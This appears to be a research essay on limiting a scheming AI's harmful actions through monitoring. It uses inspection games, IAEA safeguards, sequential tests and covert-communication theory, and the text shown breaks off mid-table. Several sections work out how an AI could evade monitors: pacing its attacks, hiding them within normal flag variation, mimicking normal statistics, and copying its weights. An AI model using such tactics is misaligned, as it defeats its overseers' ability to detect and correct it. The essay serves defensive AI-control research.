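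For example, suppose a key is 100 gigabytes long and spyware can send out one gigabyte a day. Logging in requires the values at 100 random positions in the key. After 50 days, an attacker that copies the key piece by piece has half of it, and the chance that this half covers all 100 positions is about 2^−100. After 90 days the chance is about one in 38,000, and after 100 days the attacker has the whole key. A real attacker might send out a summary computed from the key instead of pieces of it, so proofs in this model allow the attacker to send any function of the key up to the size limit.

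A limit per period gives lasting protection against the mobile adversary because its old shares become useless. The spyware's gains add up until the owner changes the key. An AI attacker could make both kinds of gains. A stolen password stops working when operators change it, but a flaw planted in a company's code stays there until someone finds it. When harms accumulate, an attacker that keeps trying at a constant rate will eventually achieve the h successes it needs, however large h is, unless operators catch it or undo some of the damage first.

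### Applying these bounds to AI monitoring

Evaluators could aim for a similar statement about a monitored AI, namely that any strategy with at most k attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of at most ε. Suppose no attempt escapes detection with a probability above s, whatever happened before it. Adding up the probabilities, as in the birthday bound, gives

ε = k × s.

This bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent and the attacker chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. With five attempts and s = 0.001, the chance of any success is at most 0.5%. For the coding agent's monitor, s would be at least 0.8, so the formula gives 4 or more, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If evaluators followed the cryptographers' practice and counted all 200,000 of the agent's actions as possible attempts, the formula would guarantee a total risk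 below 1% only if s were below one in 20 million.

The main obstacle is finding a value of s that holds for every strategy. For the PIN, the figure of one in a million follows from how the server generated the PIN. For a monitor, evaluators measure the catch probability on attacks that people or models have written, and other attacks might escape far more often. A monitor that averages d = 0.2 on a test set might catch less than 1% of the attempts a capable attacker would choose.

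Cryptography depends partly on experience too. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and a full bound for CBC mode includes a separate term for the chance that an attacker breaks the cipher. Cryptographers believe this term is tiny because experts have publicly attacked AES for more than two decades without breaking it. An AI monitor has a much shorter record, and some of that record stops applying when the monitor is used on a more capable model.

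Operators can, however, set part of the catch probability themselves. If reviewers wait until the coding agent has finished its 10,000 actions for the week and then pick 50 at random, they have a 0.5% chance of reading any given action, and the agent cannot change that. This is a fortieth of the 20% assumed for review guided by the monitor, and the reviewers still have to recognise a harmful action when they read it.

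## How should an inspector spread limited checks over time?

Reading 50 randomly chosen actions a week is one way to use limited checks. Game theorists have asked since the 1960s whether an inspector can do better, at first for Cold War arms agreements. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who can make a few visits over a larger number of periods, and a country that wants to break an agreement once. The country sees each visit, so it knows how many are left. It would also know when to cheat if the visits followed a fixed timetable, so the inspector has to visit at random. The probabilities are hard to choose because an inspector who uses up the visits early leaves the remaining periods unguarded.

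### Dresher's game with more than one violation

In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), von Stengel models an inspector who has A checks to use over N periods and a violator who can make up to k attempts, at most one per period. A check always catches an attempt made in the same period, and the first catch ends the game. The inspector doesn't learn what happened in periods without a check. Each successful attempt can bring a different reward. Von Stengel gives the example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable.

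Let g be the reward for the next success, and let a caught violator pay a penalty of c times g. (Von Stengel writes r for the reward and b for the penalty factor.) Whatever the violator gains, the inspector loses. V(N, A, k) is the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can, so it is zero or negative. In each period the two sides choose at the same time, with these payoffs to the inspector:

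| | Violator behaves | Violator makes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | V(N − 1, A − 1, k) | c × g, and play ends |
| Inspector doesn't check | V(N − 1, A, k) | V(N − 1, A, k − 1) − g |

If the inspector has a check for every remaining period, the violator commits no violations and V is zero. If no checks remain, the violator takes all the rewards it still has time for.

The smallest interesting case has two periods, one check and one intended violation, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of c for being caught. Suppose the inspector checks the first period with probability p. A violator that waits can act safely in the second period if the check has been used, and otherwise does nothing, so waiting gains p on average. Acting in the first period gains (1 − p) − cp on average. The violator would choose whichever option gained more, so the inspector makes them equal by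 setting p = 1/(2 + c). This gives p = 1/2 with no penalty and p = 1/3 with c = 1, because the penalty already discourages an early attempt and the inspector can save the check for later more often.

The general solution uses binomial coefficients. Write C(N, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of N, and let

S(N, A) = C(N, 0)c^A + C(N, 1)c^(A − 1) + … + C(N, A).

The inspector should check the current period with probability

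p = S(N − 1, A − 1) / S(N, A).

If g_i is the reward for the i-th success, the violator's expected gain is

(g_1 C(N − 1, A) + g_2 C(N − 2, A) + … + g_k C(N − k, A)) / S(N, A).

After each period, the inspector recalculates p from the periods and checks that remain.

### The schedule doesn't depend on the budget, but the loss does

The formula for p depends on N, A and c, but not on k or the rewards. The inspector can therefore use the best schedule without knowing how many violations the other side intends or how many have already succeeded.

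The reason is easiest to see with c = 0, where a catch ends play with no further penalty. Then p is A/N, and the inspector is equally likely to check any set of A periods. Suppose the violator has no limit on attempts. If it acts in every period until it is caught, it succeeds in the periods before the first check. If it waits until the last check has passed and then acts freely, it succeeds in the periods after that check. These two gaps have the same average length in a random set of periods, so the patient violator gains nothing by watching the inspector. Von Stengel had no comparable intuition for positive penalties and regarded the algebra as the best explanation available.

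The expected number of successes does depend on k. The table assumes 100 periods, equal rewards and c = 0.

| Budget k | Expected successes, 10 checks | Expected successes, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| 90 | 8.18 | 3.81 |

With 10 checks, the inspector checks each period with probability 0.1 whatever the attacker's budget, k. An AI developer could likewise decide when to check without settling how many attempts a scheming AI would make. Estimating the harm and deciding how many checks to run still require a value for k. The estimated harm varies ninefold down the middle column, and ten extra checks prevent a tenth of a success if k is 1 but more than four successes if k is 90.

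For the coding agent, 50 random checks a week add up to 1,000 checks on 200,000 actions. If reviewers recognised every harmful action they read and stopped the agent at once, an attacker with five attempts would expect 4.93 successes, and one with unlimited attempts would expect about 199. Random checks alone therefore barely reduce the successes of an attacker who makes few attempts, but they limit a persistent attacker to succeeding on about 0.1% of its opportunities. That limit would be much weaker if reviewers read the sampled actions in weekly batches, because the agent could act all week before anyone looked.

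### When the last step is worth the most

A scheming AI might value its last step far more than the earlier ones. For example, it might need five uncaught actions to copy its weights to an outside computer, and the first four would be useless alone. Unequal rewards don't change the inspector's schedule. With 100 periods, 10 checks and c = 0, the inspector still checks each period with probability 0.1, and the AI completes all five steps with probability 58%. If it needs 20 steps, the probability is 9.5%.

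Von Stengel's second theorem shows that, if every success has some value, the best schedule is independent of k only when the penalty for an attempt is proportional to its reward. If one attempt carries ten times the penalty of another, it must also offer ten times the reward.

Whether this fits an AI depends on what the AI loses when operators catch it. If shutdown only stops it from taking its remaining harmful steps, then c = 0 and the independence holds, however valuable the last step is. But an AI might also want to keep running or avoid retraining, and it would lose that whichever step it was caught at. Suppose it loses 10 units if it is retrained, gains 1 by altering a log, and gains 100 by copying its weights. The penalty is then ten times the reward for altering a log and a tenth of the reward for copying the weights. With two periods and one check left, the inspector should check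 the first period with probability 8% if the AI's next step is to alter a log and 48% if it is to copy its weights. The right schedule therefore depends on how far the AI has got, which the inspector doesn't know.

Undoing earlier damage also changes the penalty, and von Stengel's proof allows for a penalty that includes repaying all previous gains. If operators restored four altered logs, an AI caught at the last step would lose 14 units, which is still only 14% of what it was trying to gain.

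A defender who is unsure about the AI's motives can use equal probabilities. A penalty may deter the AI from making an attempt, but it can't make an attempt more likely to succeed, so expected successes under the equal-probability schedule are never higher than the figures in the table. The drawback is that this schedule doesn't take advantage of deterrence when a penalty would deter the AI.

### Checks that miss violations

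Von Stengel assumes that a check never misses, and leaves errors to later work. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, include them in a game with a single period. Let λ be the chance that a check catches a violation, G the violator's gain if it escapes and F the fine if it doesn't. The inspector's equilibrium probability of checking is

G / (λ(G + F)).

If the fine equals the gain from a violation, the inspector checks half the time when checks are perfect and 83% of the time when they catch 60% of violations. Once λ, the share of violations a check catches, falls to one half, even constant checking doesn't make violators lose on average. For constant checking to do that, the fine has to exceed (1 − λ)/λ times the gain, which is four times the gain when checks catch 20% of violations.

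Weak checks allow the most extra successes when the attacker's budget is large. If the schedule is still 10 random checks in 100 periods, but each check catches only 40% of the attempts made in its period, a violator that uses its attempts in the earliest periods expects 0.96 successes with k = 1, up from 0.90 with perfect checks. With k = 5 the figure rises from 3.67 to 4.43, and with k = 90 from 8.18 to 21.8. An evaluator who assumes one attempt would therefore see little difference between weak and perfect checks.

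The violator can also choose a method that is hard to detect. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the inspector fixes a false-alarm rate and then, among the tests with that rate, picks the one that misses least often against the violator's best method. For an AI monitor, this means λ should come from the attacks the monitor handles worst.

Reviewers also have to decide how thorough to be. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two possible violators. If each additional bit of effort improves detection more than the last, the inspector should pick one of the two at random and concentrate on it. If each improves detection less than the last, the inspector should divide the effort. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for two transcripts, and a full hour on one catches 60% of the violations in it.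 Choosing one at random then gives a 30% chance of catching any given violation. That is better than splitting the hour if half an hour on a transcript catches only 20% of its violations, but worse if half an hour catches 40%. A developer would need to measure how detection changes with reading time before telling its reviewers to read more transcripts or to read them more closely.

### The gain from announcing a random schedule

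In arms control, catching a violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means the agreement has failed, so the inspector has a reason to announce a random inspection schedule in advance. Michael Maschler pointed this out in the 1960s, and von Stengel shows it for k violations.

Consider again two periods, one check and one intended violation, with c = 1. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a catch. Without an announcement, the violator acts in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 0.67 on average. Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to checking the first period with probability 1/3, the same probability as before. The violator gains equally from acting and waiting, but announcing a very slightly higher probability would make waiting better. In the solution, the violator therefore commits no violation while the check remains.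 The inspector then loses only when the check is used in the first period, for an average loss of 0.33.

The violator must be able to verify the inspector's commitment to check with a given probability. Otherwise, an inspector who expects good behaviour is tempted to skip the check and save it for later, and a violator who suspects this will commit the violation. Von Stengel describes making the commitment verifiable with a roulette wheel whose probabilities both sides can confirm.

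Commitment helps the inspector only a little if the violator fears no penalty. With 100 periods, 10 checks, k = 1 and the same loss for a catch, it reduces the inspector's loss from 0.95 to 0.90. If the penalty is ten times the reward, commitment reduces the loss from 0.95 to 0.16. Without commitment, the heavier penalty doesn't help the inspector, because the inspector responds by checking less in the early periods. George Tsebelis, whom Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite, drew a similar conclusion about policing, that harsher sentences change how often the authorities enforce the law but not the amount of crime.

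The remaining loss of 0.16 comes from the fixed number of checks. A violator that can count them has a 16% chance of seeing the last one used while there is still time to act. An inspector could instead check each period independently with probability 0.1, so that the checks never run out. An attempt would then gain 0.9 and lose 1 on average, so a violator facing that penalty would never make one. However, the workload would be uneven, with more than 15 checks about 4% of the time. Von Stengel suggests writing an overall frequency into a treaty instead of a fixed number.

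Unlike the arms inspector, a developer might not mind catching a violation, because catching a scheming AI in the act gives strong evidence that it is scheming, while an AI that behaves until the checks run out gives none. The penalty figures also hold only if the AI cares about the penalty and believes the announcement. The safer lesson is to avoid a fixed total of checks that an AI could count down, and to hide which actions reviewers have already read.

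### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

Nuclear safeguards apply some of these ideas. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It measures diversion in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It resembles h, the number of successes needed, but is measured in kilograms.

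The agency also sets timeliness goals for detecting the loss of a significant quantity. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the standard goals. The agency allows longer ones for some states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. The table lists the standard goals alongside the agency's estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235.

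| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

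A state could take 8 kg of plutonium at once or 100 grams at a time. The IAEA calls the first abrupt diversion and the second protracted diversion, and has a separate goal for each. The timeliness goal covers abrupt diversion, which inspectors can detect with frequent interim checks of the inventory. For protracted diversion, inspectors compare what entered a plant, what left and what remains over a longer accounting period, which reveals the total unless the amounts taken are small enough to fall within measurement error. AI developers need a similar pair of tests, because a quick check that would detect 50 harmful actions in an hour could easily miss 50 spread over a year.

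The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. In 2024, by its own count, it made just over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per site. Inspectors can't visit every site monthly, but a camera or an unbroken seal can show what happened between visits.

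Cochran, a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought the goals inadequate. He wrote in 2005 that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member countries. He also objected that one month is much longer than the 7 to 10 days a state needs to shape metal into weapon parts. He found that estimate realistic because Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Even detection within days would leave too little time for diplomacy to stop the state, which is the problem of response delay. His organisation had also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. If so, inspectors could meet every goal while a state collected enough for several bombs.

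Random timing would help when inspections are a month apart and a prohibited job takes only ten days. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a state can start on the second and finish long before they return. If they come on any given day with probability 1/30, the same job escapes inspection 71% of the time. However, random visits occasionally leave long gaps, with a 13% chance of no visit in any given 60-day period. Inspectors at centrifuge plants that enrich uranium combine fixed and unpredictable timing. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's account, in which they make routine monthly visits and also enter the centrifuge halls under procedures designed to preserve some surprise.

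Iran is the plainest case of the goals not being met. In June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities. Inspections stopped when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month. By the end of July the agency had reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that verification was overdue (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). A year after the attacks, the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). In November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says that talks on monitoring can't proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran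 tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

Four Western governments noted in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that, without access, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it couldn't verify. An AI developer is less likely to lose access this way because it can read the AI's logs without the AI's permission. But it can still fall behind for the reason Cochran gave, too few inspectors, and it should then withhold a conclusion about the unread logs too.

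### When takeovers stay hidden

Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest introduced the game FlipIt in 2012, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a server. Either can seize control at any moment at a fixed cost, and neither can see who has control without making a move. The game has no budget k, so the number of attacks depends on whether they are worth their cost. Suppose the defender resets the server every T days and the attacker doesn't know which days. A takeover at a random moment then lasts T/2 days on average. If each takeover costs the attacker the value of three days of control, the defender can make attacks unprofitable by resetting the server more often than every six days. An attacker that learns the timetable can strike just after each reset and keep control for nearly all of the T days, so the defender would have to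 reset the server at least every three days.

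## How many actions can stay hidden in the statistics of normal activity?

An inspector catches a violation by looking at the specific action that broke the rules, but operators can also notice that a whole record looks wrong without knowing which actions caused this. If the coding agent's monitor usually raises about 100 flags a week and raises 180 this week, something has probably changed, even if each flag looks harmless on its own.

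Rare harmful actions are hard to find individually because false alarms far outnumber real ones. Counting flags doesn't require reading the flagged actions, but it misses an attacker that keeps its total within the normal variation in flag counts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an AI takes a million actions, 10 of which are attacks, and a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless actions. The monitor raises 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alert at random has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an attack. People tend to expect a much higher chance because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Flagging every attack would add only one real alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones.

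Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects computer intrusions. In his example, a site logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it never misses an intrusion. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, it can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that even the detectors with the fewest false alarms could achieve this rate while catching at least half of intrusions.

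Reviewers' patience matters too. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version of the paper, Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. But studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. People whose job is to read an AI's flags may be more patient, but in the example above they would read about 1,100 false alerts for each real one.

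A second filter helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it discards 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, reviewers have about 108 alerts left, of which 8 are real.

### Adding up weak evidence

Statistical methods can combine many observations that mean little individually. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless actions (f = 0.01) and half of harmful ones (d = 0.5). Here d depends only on the monitor, because flags can be counted without anyone reading them. If 41 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, the monitor flags 1.2% of all actions, up from 1% when none are harmful.

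Operators can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide between two such rates as early as possible. The test keeps a running total that changes with every action. A flag is 1.2 times as likely at the suspicious rate as at the normal one, so each flag adds the logarithm of 1.2, or about 0.18. An unflagged action is slightly less likely at the suspicious rate, so each one subtracts 0.002. About 90 unflagged actions cancel out one flag. Operators conclude that the agent is attacking if the total reaches an upper limit, and clear the agent if it reaches a lower one.

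For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are about 2.9 and −2.9. If the agent is attacking at this rate, the test takes about 14,000 actions on average. A fixed-length test would need about 29,000 actions for the same accuracy.

Wald's test suits an agent that has behaved the same way from the start, but a scheming AI might behave well for ten weeks and then begin to attack. By then the test would have cleared it. If operators had instead kept adding to the total, it would have fallen to about −18, and the agent could attack for nine weeks before the total returned to zero.

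The cumulative-sum test, or CuSum, solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so good behaviour can't build up a negative total that offsets later bad behaviour. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) credits the procedure to Page and cites a proof by Moustakides that it has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any test with the same average time between false alarms.

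Operators choose a threshold H for the total at which they raise the alarm. Let I be the average amount of evidence that each action adds during an attack. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use these formulas, which are exact if evidence arrives continuously and approximate for separate actions:

average time between false alarms = (e^H − H − 1) / I

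average delay before detection = (e^(−H) + H − 1) / I.

For the agent with 41 attacks per 10,000 actions, I is about 0.00019. With H = 4.6, operators get about one false alarm a year and detect the attacks after about two weeks, when the agent has made about 80. With H = 6.9, they get about one false alarm a decade, and the delay rises to just over three weeks. Raising H makes false alarms much rarer for a modest increase in delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with H, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

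### The square root law

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) studied a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit by radio without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting at all. They proved that over n uses of a noisy channel she can hide a number of bits proportional to √n, so hiding ten times as many bits takes 100 times as many uses. If she sends more than that, then as n grows either Willie almost certainly detects her or her receiver can't decode the message reliably.

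The law holds because signals and noise add up differently. If Alice adds a small amount of power P to each use, her total contribution is nP. Random noise partly cancels out, so its total typically strays from the average by an amount proportional to √n. To stay hidden, she has to keep nP below some multiple of √n, so P must be below a multiple of 1/√n. At such low power, the number of bits she can send per use is proportional to P, so n uses carry about n × 1/√n = √n bits.

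Willie doesn't need to know anything about Alice's code. In the proof, he measures the average power and compares it with a threshold that moves closer to the normal noise level as n grows.

The same reasoning applies to counting an AI's flags. Over N harmless actions the monitor raises Nf flags on average, with a standard deviation of √(Nf(1 − f)). Replacing a harmless action with a harmful one adds d − f flags on average. The number of attacks that raises the expected count by two standard deviations is therefore

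2√(Nf(1 − f)) / (d − f).

| Actions | Expected false alarms | Standard deviation | Attacks for a two-standard-deviation rise | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 41 | 0.41% |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 44.5 | 182 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 406 | 0.04% |

A hundred times as many actions can hide only ten times as many attacks, so operators gain from pooling their data. If they judged each week of the coding agent's work separately, the agent could make 41 attacks every week, or about 810 over its 20-week deployment. If they also compared the 20-week total with the total they expected, 182 attacks over the whole deployment would stand out as much as 41 do in a single week.

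Two standard deviations is a rough marker, and an attacker at that level would be taking a large risk, because an observer who put the threshold halfway between the normal and raised counts would judge correctly about 84% of the time. Research on covert communication usually sets a stricter standard, in which the observer's chances of a false alarm and of a miss must add up to nearly 1, as they would for someone guessing. If the sum must be at least 0.9, the attacker can hide about 5 attacks in 10,000 actions, or 51 in a million.

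By the stricter standard, the coding agent could hide about 23 attacks among its 200,000 actions, more than its assumed budget of five. Those five would add two or three flags to about 2,000 others. Counting flags therefore can't protect against a harm that needs only a few successful attacks, but it can limit one that needs hundreds.

### Hidden packets and hidden jobs

The law also holds for countable events, which resemble flags more than radio power does. In Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues' *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019), Alice inserts extra packets into a stream between two other people. Willie knows the normal pattern of timings but can't tell who sent a given packet. Alice can hide a number of packets proportional to √N among N legitimate ones. If she and the legitimate sender both transmit at random moments at steady average rates, the total count contains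 all the evidence, so analyzing the timings as well doesn't help Willie.

*Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi, 2026) considers a server owner who secretly runs extra jobs alongside a customer's. For each busy spell, the customer sees either how many jobs the server completed or how long the spell lasted. In both cases, the owner can hide a number of extra jobs proportional to √n over n busy spells, but seeing job counts restricts the owner at least as much as seeing durations.

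For example, suppose the customer's jobs keep the server busy half the time and the customer sees job counts. Under the 0.9 standard used above, the owner could hide about 49 extra jobs among the customer's 20,000 over 10,000 busy spells. An AI that ran unauthorised jobs on its developer's computers would face a similar limit. It could hide fewer jobs if the record were more informative, but the number would still grow with the square root of the workload.

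### Attackers that slow down

An attacker that makes half as many attacks per action produces only a quarter as much evidence per action, because for small changes the evidence grows with the square of the change in the flag rate. Bash and colleagues identify this as the mathematical source of the square root law. An attacker can therefore make more attacks before detection by slowing down, up to a point.

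The table applies the CuSum formulas to an agent that takes 10,000 actions a week and a monitor with f = 0.01 and d = 0.5. Operators accept one false alarm a year on average and tune their test to the agent's actual attack rate.

| Attacks a week | Average weeks before detection | Attacks before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2 | 80 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 5 | 21 | 105 |
| 2 | 34 | 70 |

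The agent does best at around ten attacks a week. Below that rate, it survives longer but accomplishes less. At two attacks a week, operators wait 34 weeks for a real alarm when false alarms arrive every 52 weeks on average, so an alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

Ramtin and colleagues proved that the maximum damage such an attacker can do before being detected grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. If operators accepted one false alarm every four years instead of one a year, the maximum of about 110 attacks would roughly double. Operators don't know the attack rate in advance, so a real test would usually do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

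### Opening the flags

The square root law limits only detection by counting. Willie can't check who sent a packet, but a reviewer can open a flag and read what the AI did. If the agent makes 41 attacks in 10,000 actions, about 20 of the week's 120 flags are attacks. Reviewers who open all 120 and recognise every flagged attack will miss the agent only if the monitor missed all 41, which has a probability of about one in two trillion. Even if they open only 50 flags at random, the agent's chance of escaping is below one in 10,000.

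Opening flags also works against attackers with small budgets. If reviewers opened every flag, the agent would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once in five attacks, even though the weekly count would look normal. Operators may not have the capacity to open every flag, particularly if the queue fills up, but reading even some of them can reveal attackers that counting would miss.

Counting actions is more useful when reading each one doesn't show whether it was malicious. For example, an AI that secretly underperforms on safety research might produce failures that each look like an honest mistake. Reviewers could learn more from the failure rate than from reading every failure, provided they knew how often an honest system would fail at the same work.

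### When operators don't know what normal looks like

These calculations assume that operators know the normal flag rate. For a newly deployed model, they may know only that it is between 0.9% and 1.1%. If the true rate is 0.9%, the agent could make about 4,000 attacks in a million actions before the overall rate reached 1.1%. That is about ten times the 406 in the earlier table. In ten million actions, it could make about 40,000. The number of hidden attacks therefore grows in proportion to N instead of √N, and collecting more data on the same agent doesn't help.

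Radio researchers have found the same effect. The overview *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that a jammer can let Alice hide a number of bits proportional to n. When the jammer's power varies unpredictably, Willie can't tell whether a stronger signal comes from Alice or the jammer.

Past behaviour is a risky guide to the normal rate because the AI may have shaped it. Axelsson warned that an attacker could train a self-learning detector to classify attacks as normal. An agent that attacked at a steady rate from its first day would leave no attack-free period for comparison. Operators could instead estimate the rate by giving the same tasks to a trusted model, but that model might work differently and so trigger false alarms at a different rate.

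Knowing more about the work also helps operators detect attacks. Suppose chance gives the agent's weekly flags a standard deviation of 10, and differences in how suspicious the tasks look contribute a separate standard deviation of 20. The combined standard deviation is about 22, so it now takes 91 attacks a week to raise the flags by two standard deviations. If operators can predict the effect of each week's tasks and subtract it, the number of attacks needed falls back to 41.

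*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of subtraction for radio. Willie has all the side information he could physically obtain, including details of the protocol, timing and calibration. He uses it to remove as much of the public signal as he can, then looks for Alice's signal in what remains. She can still hide a number of bits proportional to √n, but the constant depends on how much variation Willie can't remove. If his leftover error has the same variance as his receiver's noise, Alice can hide twice as many bits as she could if he subtracted the public signal perfectly.

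Alice should also transmit most where the remaining noise is greatest. Ahmadi and colleagues found that her best plan uses four times as much power when the noise variance doubles. An AI could similarly save its attacks for the kinds of work whose flag counts are hardest to predict, so operators should judge each kind of work against its own normal variation.

Their result requires Willie to know how much variation remains after the subtraction. If he stays uncertain about that no matter how long he watches, the square root law may fail and Alice may be able to hide a constant number of bits per use.

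### Imitating normal activity, and leaving marks that never occur in it

An attacker that can reproduce the statistics of normal activity can escape the law, even when operators know those statistics exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) works out when this is possible for channels with a finite set of signals. Suppose the channel outputs random ones and zeros in equal numbers when Alice sends nothing. She has one signal that usually produces a one and another that usually produces a zero. If she sends both equally often, Willie sees the same even mixture as he does during silence, but a receiver who shares her secret code can read the message. She can then communicate at a constant rate for as long as she likes.

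A scheming AI could do something similar with flags. If the monitor flags 5% of one type of attack and none of another, and the agent uses the second type four times as often as the first, 1% of its attacks are flagged overall. The agent could also make its harmless work look less suspicious. The 41 attacks in the earlier example add about 20 flags, which it could offset by avoiding false alarms on about 2,000 harmless actions. In either case, reviewers couldn't detect the attacks from the total number of flags, though they might still find them by opening the flags.

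Moving existing events can also be safer than adding new ones. In *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (2016), the sender can't insert packets but can delay other people's. If she first builds up a stock of packets and shares a long enough secret with the receiver, she can use the gaps between packets to encode a number of bits proportional to the total time. An observer who only counts an agent's actions could likewise miss information the agent sends through their timing.

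The opposite extreme favours the defender. Wang and colleagues note that Alice should never use a signal that can produce an effect silence never produces, because observing that effect once would prove that she was transmitting. If every useful signal has such an effect, she can't hide at all. *Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels* (Sheikholeslami, Bash and colleagues, 2016) lists this among five exceptions to the square root law. In the other four, she can covertly send a constant number of bits in total, a number proportional to log n or to √n log n, or bits at a constant rate.

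Perhaps no legitimate task involves an AI sending model weights to an unknown outside computer. If so, operators could recognize this as abnormal from a single reliable record, without counting how often it happens.

Marks that are merely rare in normal work are useful too. Suppose operators keep a separate count for a type of flag that appears on one harmless action in 10,000 but on half of attacks. In a million actions, about 40 attacks would raise that count by two standard deviations, compared with 406 when f was 1%. Dividing the false-alarm rate by 100 divides the number of attacks that can hide by about 10. A single total for all flags loses this advantage, because the common false alarms hide changes in the rare ones.

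## Which limits on a scheming AI's attempts are reasonable to assume?

Random checks, human review and counting flags all work better against an attacker that has to act often. Any limit on attempts therefore has to start from h, the number of uncaught harmful actions a particular harm requires.

### Successes needed and catches allowed

If an attacker must achieve all its successes before it is first caught, it reaches h successes with probability (1 − d)^h. For the coding agent, with d = 0.2, the same monitor leaves an 80% chance of a harm that takes one success and about a one in 70,000 chance of a harm that takes 50.

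However, operators might not stop the system at the first catch, because a single strange action can look like a mistake. In its first report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic (2025) expected that a handful of clear attempts could lead it to withdraw a model, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. The table compares stopping at the first catch with stopping at the third, for an attacker with no limit on attempts.

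| Successes needed (h) | Chance if operators stop at the first catch | Chance if they stop at the third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 11% | 56% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.09% |

The last column is the sum of the chances of zero, one and two catches before the final success. For ten successes this is 0.8^10 × (1 + 10 × 0.2 + 55 × 0.04), where 10 and 55 are the numbers of ways to place one or two catches among the successes. A ten-step harm is about five times as likely if operators stop the system at the third catch instead of the first. An evaluator who assumes an immediate stop should therefore check that operators would stop a useful system after one suspicious action.

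### How often each harm would require an AI to act

Anthropic defines "sabotage risk" as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the company's models as of summer 2025. The report covers nine pathways to harm, mainly for Claude Opus 4. For each, Anthropic assessed how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest single action would be, and how much reassurance came from monitoring.

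| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
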